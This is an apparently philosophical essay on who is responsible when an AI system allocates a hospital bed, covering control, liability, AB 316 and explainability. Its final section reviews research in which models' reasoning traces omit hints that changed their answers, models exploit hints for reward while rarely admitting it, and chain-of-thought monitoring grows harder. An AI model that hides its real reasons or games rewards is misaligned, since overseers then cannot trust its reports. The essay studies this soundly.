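In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that people keep control over AI systems because somebody has to start them. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio thinks the robots do not decide to adapt, because they are only executing a program that allows for adaptation. The factory also can't refuse to start, unlike a person, who can stay in bed when the alarm goes off.

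Calderonio thinks a commander can be blamed for sending out an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. In his view, the commander meets the control condition because he could have left the weapon switched off and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

This is a good reason to hold people responsible for switching a system on, but a weaker reason to hold them responsible for everything the system then does. Suppose a manager started the hospital's system in January, and it had assigned 2,000 beds before it came to Omar. She controlled whether the hospital used the system, but she had no say in who got the last bed. She doesn't gain that control just because the system isn't an agent. Stones can't make decisions either, but that doesn't give someone who starts a rockslide any more control over where they land. The person who started it may still be to blame for the damage, depending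 on what they knew about the slope and whether they had a good reason to take the risk. Calderonio himself says his argument may narrow the gap without entirely closing it.

### Guidance control through a machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree that people can control what an autonomous system does, but they require more than a button. A person who presses one by reflex whenever a light comes on has little real control. They extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control to people who act through a machine, and they set two conditions:

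- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** It is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human who helped to design or operate it.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues mention a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but doesn't track its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. They take tracing to require a person who understands what the system can do and is in a suitable position to bear responsibility for it.

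The test with altered patient files could show whether the hospital's system meets the first condition. Suppose the hospital wants its staff to honour promises. If adding a promise to a patient's file changes the system's decision, and a medical director understands the system and can change its priorities, the hospital controls who gets a bed even though no doctor approves each choice. Baum and colleagues recommend this kind of control for AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to check individually. The user sets the agent's rules and values in advance, then revises them after inspecting what the agent has done.

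This account is a much more useful guide to design than the start button, but it is less helpful after a failure. If the system ignores Omar's promise, it wasn't tracking the hospital's reasons, so the hospital lacked meaningful control over that decision. The account on its own would then seem to make the hospital less responsible because its system was worse. To avoid that result, we have to add that the hospital had a duty not to rely on a system it couldn't control.

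### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, defend a duty of this kind. They also argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. On their definition, a gap exists if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They object as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
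3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

The argument works against their own definition when the machine can't be blamed either, but it doesn't refute Himmelreich's. His definition requires only that nobody be fully responsible for something a human would have been responsible for. It doesn't require that blame be fitting, so it contains no contradiction.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult. We accept that young children aren't to blame for what they do. But if a hospital let a four-year-old assign its beds, people would still ask who had put the child in charge.

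Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people see responsibility gaps where there are none because they overlook two possibilities. Sometimes a death is an accident and blame isn't fitting. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, like the drunk driver Van. Similarly, if you sabotage a car, you may be to blame when somebody else crashes it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the real problem a control gap. A machine has one if it responds to moral reasons, or behaves as if it did, less well than its risk to others requires. The gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. The people who design, make and regulate the machine have a duty to close it, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to do so. In the hospital, the developer could make the system a moral agent that understands promises. The hospital could give a doctor enough information and authority to correct its decisions. Engineers could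 make the ward software block any order that breaks a recorded promise. Or regulators could keep the system out of intensive care.

If everybody has done this duty and a patient still dies, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say nobody is to blame. Kiener thinks somebody is still answerable. In his example, a lorry driver kills a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say the death had nothing to do with him, and the child's parents can demand an account from him, even if all he can say is that he did his best. According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. Many people who build and use AI meet this condition, so he thinks there is an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

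Shoemaker disagrees about the driver, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. Perhaps the driver only has a duty to speak to the parents and isn't responsible for the death in any deeper sense. On either view, Omar's family could expect somebody from the hospital to meet them.

### Licences, liability and insurance

List wants regulators to settle who is responsible before a system goes into use. He would permit an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, can be held responsible for what it does. They might also need assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation. If engineers can't make a machine responsible but society still wants to use it, he suggests strict liability, which the food industry already faces. The machine's owner or operator would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they weren't at fault.

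Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that finding someone to accept responsibility doesn't make up for a lack of control. A rich company could accept liability for a dangerous system and treat the payments as a business cost.

Da Silva raises different objections in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. He thinks insisting on moral machines could be harmful, because a medical system might save many lives without being a moral agent. Suppose doctors' mistakes in assigning beds cause 50 deaths a year, and an AI system's mistakes would cause 35. Banning the system would result in 15 more deaths a year than using it. Regulators could instead check its performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

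List's rule would still allow this system if someone accepted liability for it, but Da Silva thinks that would be unfair. A gap arises only when nobody is fully responsible, so making one party fully liable gives it more than its share. The harms could also be far larger than in ordinary cases of strict liability. And if a system keeps learning after its sale, its programmers and the hospital may both lack the kind of control a board has over a company. Da Silva would prefer no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without making anyone liable for harms they weren't morally responsible for.

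The charge of unfairness seems overstated, because strict liability doesn't imply moral blame and a company that accepts it in return for permission to sell a profitable product has little reason to complain. Da Silva says that someone must first show who could justifiably accept this role. His best candidate is the company behind the system, but he thinks holding it liable would only apply existing corporate liability and wouldn't need a special rule for AI. That makes List's rule less original, but no worse.

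Strict liability could still discourage hospitals from using a safer system. Suppose the system's mistakes would cause 35 deaths and the doctors' mistakes would cause 50, 20 of them through negligence. If the hospital had to pay for every death the system caused, but only for the doctors' negligent ones, it would pay less by keeping the doctors in charge, and 15 more patients would die. Insurance could avoid this problem, but if every hospital paid the same premium, none would have a financial reason to buy a safer system. Premiums would need to depend on each system's safety record.

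### The machine as a scapegoat

Some critics worry that calling machines responsible will help companies avoid responsibility. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that the more we treat AI systems as human, the easier it becomes for their creators to escape blame. Matthias also seems to be concerned about companies. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

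The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that machines can't be responsible. It also assumes that blaming the machine leaves less blame for the company. Baum and colleagues reject this assumption, saying that responsibility "is not a pie". If the hospital set poor priorities and the developer's system failed to follow them properly, each may be fully answerable for the same death. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, follows the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel in holding that shared responsibility doesn't rule out individual responsibility. So even if the hospital's system were a responsible agent, the hospital could be just as much to blame.

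A company that deliberately uses a machine to escape blame would be in an even worse position. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that setting up a machine to do wrong for that purpose is itself a reason to blame whoever did it.

Compensation, however, is often a fixed sum that has to be divided. If a court awards a family $1 million and divides it according to fault, the family loses any share assigned to a machine with no money, unless someone else has to pay it. Public blame can work the same way because people have limited attention. A newspaper that spends a week on the machine may report little about the executives. Anyone who wants to hold machines responsible should therefore keep the rules on who pays separate from judgments of responsibility.

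### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant winning with this argument, but it describes one that tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

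Under the law, defendants may still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. Because the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, it isn't the strict liability that List suggests. Business groups had feared that the bill would keep such evidence out of court, and senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that it would not. A defendant might try to name the AI as the other "entity", but this would bring back the defence that the law forbids.

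AB 316 therefore blocks only part of the reasoning behind the responsibility gap. In a California court, the hospital's developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the system made its own decision. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the decision, which is closer to Matthias's argument. The law doesn't address whether a machine can be morally responsible.

### Who answers for the bed

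The table applies these ideas to three versions of the bed case, assuming that the system itself is exempt or excused.

| What happens | Intruder | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth has the better chance and gets the bed, and Omar dies | None | Answerable for its priorities and for using the system | Answerable for how it trained and tested the system |
| The system ignores a promise to Omar, and he dies | None | To blame if it knew of the flaw or skipped reasonable checks | To blame if it hid the flaw or tested carelessly |
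| An intruder makes the system give Omar the bed, and Ruth dies | To blame for Ruth's death | To blame if it neglected security or ignored an alarm | To blame if it left a weakness it should have fixed or disclosed |

In the first version, the hospital has to defend its policy of favouring patients who are more likely to survive. If the policy is reasonable, Omar's family has no one to blame, though they can still demand an answer. The developer can explain how it tested the system, but the hospital decided to use it in intensive care without a doctor's approval, so the family should go to the hospital first.

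In the hacked version, if the hospital and the developer both took sensible precautions, they don't deserve blame, but they owe the family an honest account of how the intruder got in. Under AB 316, the hospital could present evidence of the intruder's fault. An intruder who had retrained the system would have "modified" it, so they couldn't argue in their defense that the system acted autonomously either.

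The second version comes closest to a true responsibility gap. Suppose the developer tested thousands of cases, including some with promises, and the hospital ran its own trials, but the flaw appeared only with an unusual wording in Omar's file. Nobody is to blame here, although a doctor who ignored the promise would have been. Insurance or strict liability could still compensate the family, and the hospital could explain what it had done to prevent such a mistake. Once the flaw is known, the hospital and the developer can no longer be excused for not knowing about it.

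## Why responsibility calls for explanations

The hospital can't tell Omar's family why Ruth got the last bed unless someone can find out why the system chose her. Philosophers of technology therefore often link responsibility to explainability. A system is explainable if people can explain its decisions to one another in terms they understand. A fixed formula is explainable because anyone can look up the rule. Many machine-learning systems lack explainability, and people call them black boxes because even their developers may be unable to say how the system reached a particular decision.

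### Knowing the instrument

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that people who use AI need explanations and that people affected by it are owed them. He assumes, without defending it, that only humans can be responsible, and he leaves open whether this reflects a fact about machines or a social convention. He grants that an AI system can act and make decisions, but takes it to lack the freedom and consciousness that responsibility traditionally requires. If only humans can be responsible, responsibility for what a system does stays with the people who develop and use it.

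To be responsible for a decision, a person must meet Aristotle's conditions of control and knowledge. Aristotle says that one thing a person can be ignorant of is the instrument he is using, and Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers often overlook this. Suppose a judge gives a defendant a longer sentence because a program rates him as likely to reoffend. She knows how long the sentence is, but if she has no idea how the program arrived at its rating, then in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing. An explanation would remove her ignorance, so the knowledge condition gives her a reason to use only systems that someone can explain.

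The argument can't apply to every instrument. Few drivers could explain how their brakes work, yet they know what they are doing when they brake, because they know what the brakes will do. The judge's case differs because the rating supplies her reason for the longer sentence. If the rating depends on the defendant's neighbourhood, she is punishing him for where he lives, whether she realises it or not. The epistemic condition therefore seems to call for explanations mainly when a system's output becomes someone's reason for acting. The judge's ignorance may also be a poor excuse, since she chose to rely on a rating she couldn't check. Coeckelbergh suggests that such reliance could even be a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility.

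### The person who asks why

People are responsible to someone as well as for something. Coeckelbergh calls the person to whom an agent must answer the "responsibility patient", usually someone affected by the action. In Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, he takes this idea partly from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who describes responsibility in terms of a trial, where a defendant has to answer a charge. His argument from the patient's side has four steps:

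1. People who are responsible for an action should be able to answer those it affects.
2. To answer them is to give reasons for the action.
3. People who act on an AI system's output can give such reasons only if they understand well enough why the system produced it.
4. So they need systems that are transparent enough for them to give an answer.

Responsibility patients include more than the people directly acted on. For an aircraft, they also include the passengers' families and friends. Coeckelbergh mentions how difficult it is to explain the Boeing 737 Max crashes to the families of the dead. Someone can also demand an explanation on behalf of a person who cannot ask, as Omar's family would for him.

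To see what this adds to the argument from knowledge, suppose the hospital's medical director knows every consideration the system weighs and could work out each decision by hand. She approves the choice of Ruth for good reasons. When Omar's family asks why he didn't get the bed, she replies that the hospital doesn't discuss its decisions. The director knows what she did, so she meets the epistemic condition. But the family still has a legitimate complaint, because she helped decide whether Omar would live and won't tell them why.

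The family's claim affects what kind of system the hospital should use, even if this one is already explainable and the director only has to speak. A director with a doctorate in statistics might understand a system that nobody could describe to Omar's mother. If the hospital owes her an answer, it needs a system whose decisions the director can explain in ordinary words.

In another case, from Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, Dun & Bradstreet refused to give details because it considered its algorithm a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports the court's ruling that such a company must describe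 the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court was interpreting data protection law, so its ruling doesn't prove a moral duty to explain. But the ruling requires an explanation that the customer can understand, as Coeckelbergh's argument would.

In their 2026 paper on oversight, Baum and colleagues say that the person in charge owes an answer before blame is decided. If she can justify or excuse what happened, she normally escapes blame; otherwise she remains open to it. Omar's family can therefore demand an explanation without first showing that anyone is to blame.

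An explanation of a system's decision doesn't have to cover everything. Coeckelbergh notes that when people explain something, they don't normally give a complete chain of causes, and nobody expects them to. They choose what the other person wants and needs to know. He recommends asking the people a system may affect what kind of explanation they would want. He also thinks society should consider whether to allow automation at all where decisions are made so fast that people can only ask why when it is too late, as in high-frequency trading and some military systems.

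### A human who can be blamed

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from blame. In their example, a manager, Herbert, decides which applicant gets an important job. If he rejects April because she is a Black woman, she can fairly blame him. But if a fully automated system rejects her for the same reason, there may be a responsibility gap. They think this is bad partly because people who may face blame have an incentive to be careful. It also seems unjust to April. Unlike the victim of a natural disaster, she was harmed by a system that many people helped to set up, so she should be able to demand an apology from somebody.

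April may not be justified in blaming the developers or the managers who bought the system. Like the maker of Matthias's lifts, they may have been unable to foresee the decision, or they may have chosen the least biased system that anyone could build. Baum and colleagues conclude that companies should often keep a "human in the loop", a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision. They allow exceptions where the stakes are very low or there is no time to hand the decision to a person, as in some driving emergencies.

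Putting Herbert in charge doesn't solve the problem if he doesn't know what he is doing. He knows that he is rejecting April's application, but if he reasonably trusts an accredited system and has no access to its reasons, he may not know that he is also discriminating against her. In that case, he isn't to blame for the discrimination. An explanation could change this. Suppose it showed him that the system gave great weight to April's college, hobbies and postcode. He might notice that the college is historically Black and that most people in the neighbourhood are Black, and check how the system ranked similar candidates. If he ignored these signs, he could no longer plead ignorance.

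Herbert also needs an explanation when the system's recommendation differs from his own judgment. Suppose he considers April one of the three best candidates, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think that any choice between his judgment and the system's recommendation would be arbitrary. Yet the system is most useful in these cases, because a recommendation that matches his judgment doesn't change his decision.

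This seems too strong if the system has a good record. If it had been right in 80 of its last 100 disagreements with Herbert, he could sensibly follow it without knowing its reasons. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that it can be hard to tell whether a hiring decision was a success. Similarly, the hospital never finds out whether Ruth would have survived without the bed. Even with a reliable record, a doctor would only be justified in trusting the system in general, and still wouldn't know whether it had overlooked something about Omar.

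### Why reasons are better than other explanations

Baum and colleagues want the system to give its reasons, meaning the considerations that led to its recommendation. A good explanation would identify the most important ones, indicate how much weight each had, and show whether any cancelled or weakened another. For Baum and colleagues, it is enough that certain information played the right part in producing the recommendation, and the system doesn't have to be aware of its reasons.

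Reasons are useful because people already use them to settle disagreements. Two people may disagree about the facts, or they may agree on the facts but disagree about what those facts support. A technical description of the system's calculations wouldn't make it easy to tell which kind of disagreement they were having. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, can also leave this unclear.

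Suppose a doctor has the final say over the bed and favours Omar, but the system recommends Ruth. It explains that it would have recommended Omar if he had not been taking a certain drug. This might mean that the drug makes him less likely to survive, or that it can distort a blood test, so the system disregarded his encouraging result. If the system stated the second reason, the doctor could look for a later test that the drug doesn't affect, and overrule the recommendation if that result was also encouraging. Baum and colleagues make the same point with a version of April's case in which her mother bribed a university to admit her. Herbert can't tell from a counterfactual explanation whether the system counted the bribe against April's character or merely stopped counting her degree in her favour.

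This is a strong argument about what Herbert and the doctor need, but other people may need something else. The Court of Justice thought it could be appropriate to tell a customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. That could help someone who wants to correct a mistake or apply again. Omar's family has no use for advice about a future application, so it is more likely to want the reasons.

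It may be hard to get reasons from a neural network because it might not contain anything that corresponds to them. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that makes roughly the same recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that system. However, such an explanation might not be accurate.

In their argument, Herbert receives the explanation, not April. But once Herbert knows the system's reasons and has made up his own mind, he can tell April why he rejected her. Giving the decision-maker an explanation can therefore make it possible to answer the person affected, though it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

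Explanations also don't ensure that April can find the right person to blame. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, people may be unable to trace a bad outcome to a particular decision, data source or person even with partial explanations. *No One to Blame* also warns that people often defer to automated advice. If the hospital's doctor approves every recommendation within seconds, the family will have someone to blame, but the hospital won't have gained much control.

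### Explanations that favour agents

The demand for explanations could affect whether machines themselves become responsible. List argues that this demand gives developers a reason to build systems that satisfy his three conditions for free will. We usually explain what people do by citing their beliefs and goals, not the firing of their neurons. If a machine had stable states that worked like beliefs and goals, we could explain its behaviour the same way.

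"Why" questions also tend to compare two possibilities. Omar's family wants to know why Ruth got the bed rather than Omar, and a natural answer assumes the system could have chosen either patient. Finally, citing the system's goals helps explain its decision only if those goals affect what it does. A machine that met all three conditions would be closer to responsible agency, though it would still need moral judgment.

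This is a good point about complex systems, but developers can also make a machine explainable by making it simpler. The survival formula is much easier to explain than a language model, and by List's standard it has no free will. Developers could also leave a complex system as it is and build a separate program to explain it, as Baum and colleagues suggest. That might satisfy users without giving the original system more stable goals. The demand for explanations therefore makes machines more like responsible agents only when a simple rule can't do the job well and developers change the system itself.

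### If machines could answer for themselves

If developers built a responsible agent, Coeckelbergh's assumption that only humans can be responsible would be false. He says that what an AI system can "say" about its decisions should serve the people who have to answer for them. But if the hospital's system were responsible for choosing Ruth, it could owe Omar's family an answer of its own. Someone might then be responsible for the choice even if the medical director didn't understand it, just as a doctor can be responsible for a decision that their manager doesn't understand.

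The family would still have a claim to an explanation, because that claim depends on what happened to Omar and not on whether a human or a machine made the choice. The hospital would also still have to answer for using the system and setting its priorities. So Coeckelbergh's argument from the responsibility patient doesn't really need his assumption, which he needs only to conclude that the answer must always come from a human.

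It is harder to say whether a machine could give a proper answer. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says that an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and sanction it. A system that could assess the family's complaint about a broken promise and tell them what it concluded would be capable of such a discussion. A system that only repeated its survival estimates would be giving the family information without discussing it. Even if a machine could discuss its actions well, the forum would still need a way to sanction it.

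Coeckelbergh doubted in 2019 that AI understood enough about social situations to explain things well to people. Today's language models can discuss a decision and respond to objections, so this practical doubt is weaker now. These abilities don't address his assumption about freedom and consciousness. In his 2021 paper, he still describes humans as the bearers of responsibility and says it is always up to them to make sense of AI.

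### Whether every AI decision needs an explanation

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) rejects the principle, popular with companies and policymakers, that AI should be explicable. Robbins thinks some decisions require an explanation no matter who or what makes them, and others don't. For example, he asks his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but she doesn't owe him a justification if she suddenly starts dancing.

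One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He thinks we should judge the program by its accuracy because it only alerts an operator. A rule that all AI must be explicable would have kept it out of use.

Coeckelbergh can accept most of this, because his argument depends on people who are affected and have reason to ask for an explanation. But the emergency program is a less clear example than it seems. Robbins mentions a concern that operators might stop noticing heart attacks that the program misses. If that happened, a caller's family could fairly ask why the operator had relied on the program. The operator might be able to answer by citing the program's accuracy, without knowing how it analysed the call.

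The "catch" in Robbins's title is a harder problem. An explanation helps us judge a decision only if we know which considerations are acceptable. But if we already know them, he argues, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that we shouldn't use opaque machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation. The decision about the bed requires one, so on his view the hospital should replace its system with something like the survival formula, or leave the choice to a doctor.

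This inference is too quick, because we can recognise acceptable considerations without knowing how to combine them. Thirty yes-or-no considerations can occur in more than a billion combinations, and listing the considerations doesn't determine how much each should count in every case. A doctor can see that a room number is irrelevant and a promise is relevant without having a formula for weighing promises against survival. An appeal court can recognise a bad reason in a judgment without being able to write a program that decides every case. Robbins is right that a simple program is preferable if it works as well, but for some decisions it won't.

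Robbins also thinks that explanations should go to the person using the system, because their purpose is to let that person accept or overrule its decisions. An applicant who learns that a bank rejected her because of her debt-to-income ratio may not know whether the ratio was high enough to justify the rejection, but a loan officer should. He accepts that applicants should sometimes get an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting an incorrect decision.

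That exception is more important than he suggests. The applicant may know nothing about lending but see that the bank still lists a debt she paid off years ago. Omar's family may be unable to check the survival estimates, but they may know about a promise that never reached his file. Even if they had no new information, Coeckelbergh would say that the hospital owed them reasons. His argument from the responsibility patient doesn't depend on who controls the system, so it applies even though an explanation gives the family no control.

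### Reasons without brain scans

If a doctor had chosen Ruth, Omar's family would have asked for the doctor's reasons, not for a scan of the doctor's brain. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that machines can likewise explain their decisions without being transparent. For her, an explanation is further communication that helps someone make sense of what happened. It succeeds if the person understands enough to respond, object or ask for more. She thinks it is a double standard to demand that machines reveal the processes behind their conclusions when we accept much less from people.

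*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by Zerilli and colleagues, raises a similar worry and reviews evidence that much human decision-making also has problems with transparency. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out their argument to oppose it. The argument's first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

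The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If human decisions are badly opaque, perhaps we should expect better explanations from both people and machines. A machine's errors may also affect more patients than one doctor's strange prejudice, since a flawed system can affect patients in every hospital that uses it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

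The comparison with brains shows that people can be responsible even if nobody can trace every step behind their decisions, but not that they can be answerable without giving reasons. A doctor who chose Ruth without knowing why couldn't satisfy Omar's family by saying that brains are complicated. Holding machines to the human standard would still require someone to give reasons for what the machines do. Neither Coeckelbergh nor Baum and colleagues ask for much more than this. Coeckelbergh doesn't demand complete transparency, and Baum and colleagues accept simplified explanations because people's explanations of their own actions are simplified too.

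### What Omar's family may ask

The table shows which question each view makes most important for the family.

| View | Main question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coeckelbergh | Why didn't Omar get the bed? | The people who use and develop the system |
| Baum and colleagues | Who made the final decision, and did they know the system's reasons? | The person in the loop, if there is one |
| List | What did the system believe and want when it chose Ruth rather than Omar? | Anyone who can explain the system as an agent |
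| Robbins | Why did the hospital use an opaque system for this decision? | The hospital |
| Esposito | What else do we need to know to make sense of the decision? | The system or the people responsible for it |

In the original bed case, no doctor approved the choice, so the family would find no human in the loop. Baum and colleagues would probably consider leaving doctors out a mistake by the hospital, unless there was too little time for a doctor to consider the system's reasons. The hospital might reply that its system makes better decisions than doctors do. That could justify using the system, but the family still wouldn't know why Ruth got the bed.

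A good answer to that question could be short. The director could give the system's survival estimates for both patients and defend the hospital's priorities. The family could then challenge the estimate for Omar, point out something missing from his file, or argue that the policy is unfair to the sickest patients.

However, this answer also reveals private medical information about Ruth, and the hospital can't fully explain why it preferred her without doing so. The Court of Justice faced a similar conflict in the credit case. It ruled that if a company thinks an explanation contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, it must give that information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person asking for the explanation may see. The hospital could let an independent doctor examine both files and tell Omar's family whether the comparison was sound.

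The family might not have a legal right to any of this. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment postponed other obligations concerning many of these systems to December 2027, which might limit the right's practical effect until then. Even when Article 86 applies, it gives the right to a person "subject to a decision", and Omar, who was subject to this one, is dead. On Coeckelbergh's broader account, Omar's parents are responsibility patients because they lost their son as a result of the decision, so the hospital owes them an answer even if no law requires it.

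## Whether a machine's explanation shows why it acted

An explanation supports a judgment about responsibility only if it gives the actual cause of the decision. The hospital owes Omar's family an explanation, but a false one could be worse than none. Suppose the system's stated reason for choosing Ruth is that she was more likely to survive, when it really chose her because her file came first. Omar's family would dispute the survival estimate, which had nothing to do with the decision, and nobody would think to check the order of the files.

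There are three ways to explain a language model's decision. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, it can give its reasons later when someone asks, or researchers can measure or alter the activity inside it. Reasoning written beforehand can be part of what caused the decision, unlike reasons given later, which are reliable only if the model can recover or work out what its reasons were. Researchers don't have to rely on what the model says about itself, but they do have to interpret what they measure.

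### Hints that change the answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it describes the reasoning that led to the answer. They usually can't see that reasoning, so one way to test a trace is to add something that could change the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic did this in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results and repeats the test on other models. In the test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably changed its answer, so a faithful trace should mention it.

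In Anthropic's tests, which used six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint's influence tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long and careful argument doesn't guarantee that a trace contains the model's real reasons. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

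Young gave 498 questions to twelve open-weight models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its result in Anthropic's study, though Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint.

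| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert favoured this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the expert's opinion. Perhaps in many traces the model mentioned the expert but presented the answer as its own conclusion. In the hospital, a model might similarly note in its trace that a senior doctor prefers Ruth, then give a medical argument for choosing her, leaving it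 unclear which determined its choice.

A search for key phrases found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the hospital showed Omar's family only the system's final answer, they could miss a reason that appeared in the trace.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful traces on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and argues for it differently each time. The hospital's system would do this if a doctor asked it "Does Ruth need the bed more than Omar?" and "Does Omar need the bed more than Ruth?" and it answered yes to both, with different arguments.

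Researchers can also test a trace by altering it. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short or inserted mistakes. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. Investigators at the hospital could delete the passage about Ruth's chances and let the system continue from there. If it still chose her every time, that passage probably didn't decide its choice.

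### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A trace may be incomplete because the model didn't need to write everything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can carry out without interpretable intermediate steps, such as a written trace. Reasoning that needs more consecutive steps has to pass through the text, much as most people can work out 6 × 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Comparing two survival estimates is a short calculation, so the hospital's system might settle on Ruth before it writes anything, and then write a trace that argues for her.

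Models seem to be getting better at reasoning without a written trace and at controlling what their traces contain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a trace if their initial training made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in model design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also give a model more control over its trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

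Checking traces for misbehaviour can still be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Developers may also be able to improve traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing traces that carry information about its own output. The method made traces easier to monitor in three models where they had deteriorated. But a trace can let a reader predict a decision without revealing its cause. If the hospital's system began every trace with the name of the patient it had already picked, a reader could predict every decision without knowing the reason for any of them.

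Rewarding a model for traces that look good may also teach it to write such traces whatever its real reasons are. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses how OpenAI accidentally let the models that scored its training runs see the traces, a mistake Anthropic also made. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made OpenAI's traces less useful for monitoring.

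### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

An obvious way to investigate a suspicious decision is to ask the system whether it meant to make it. Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can answer that kind of question in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", Claude Opus 4.1 typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

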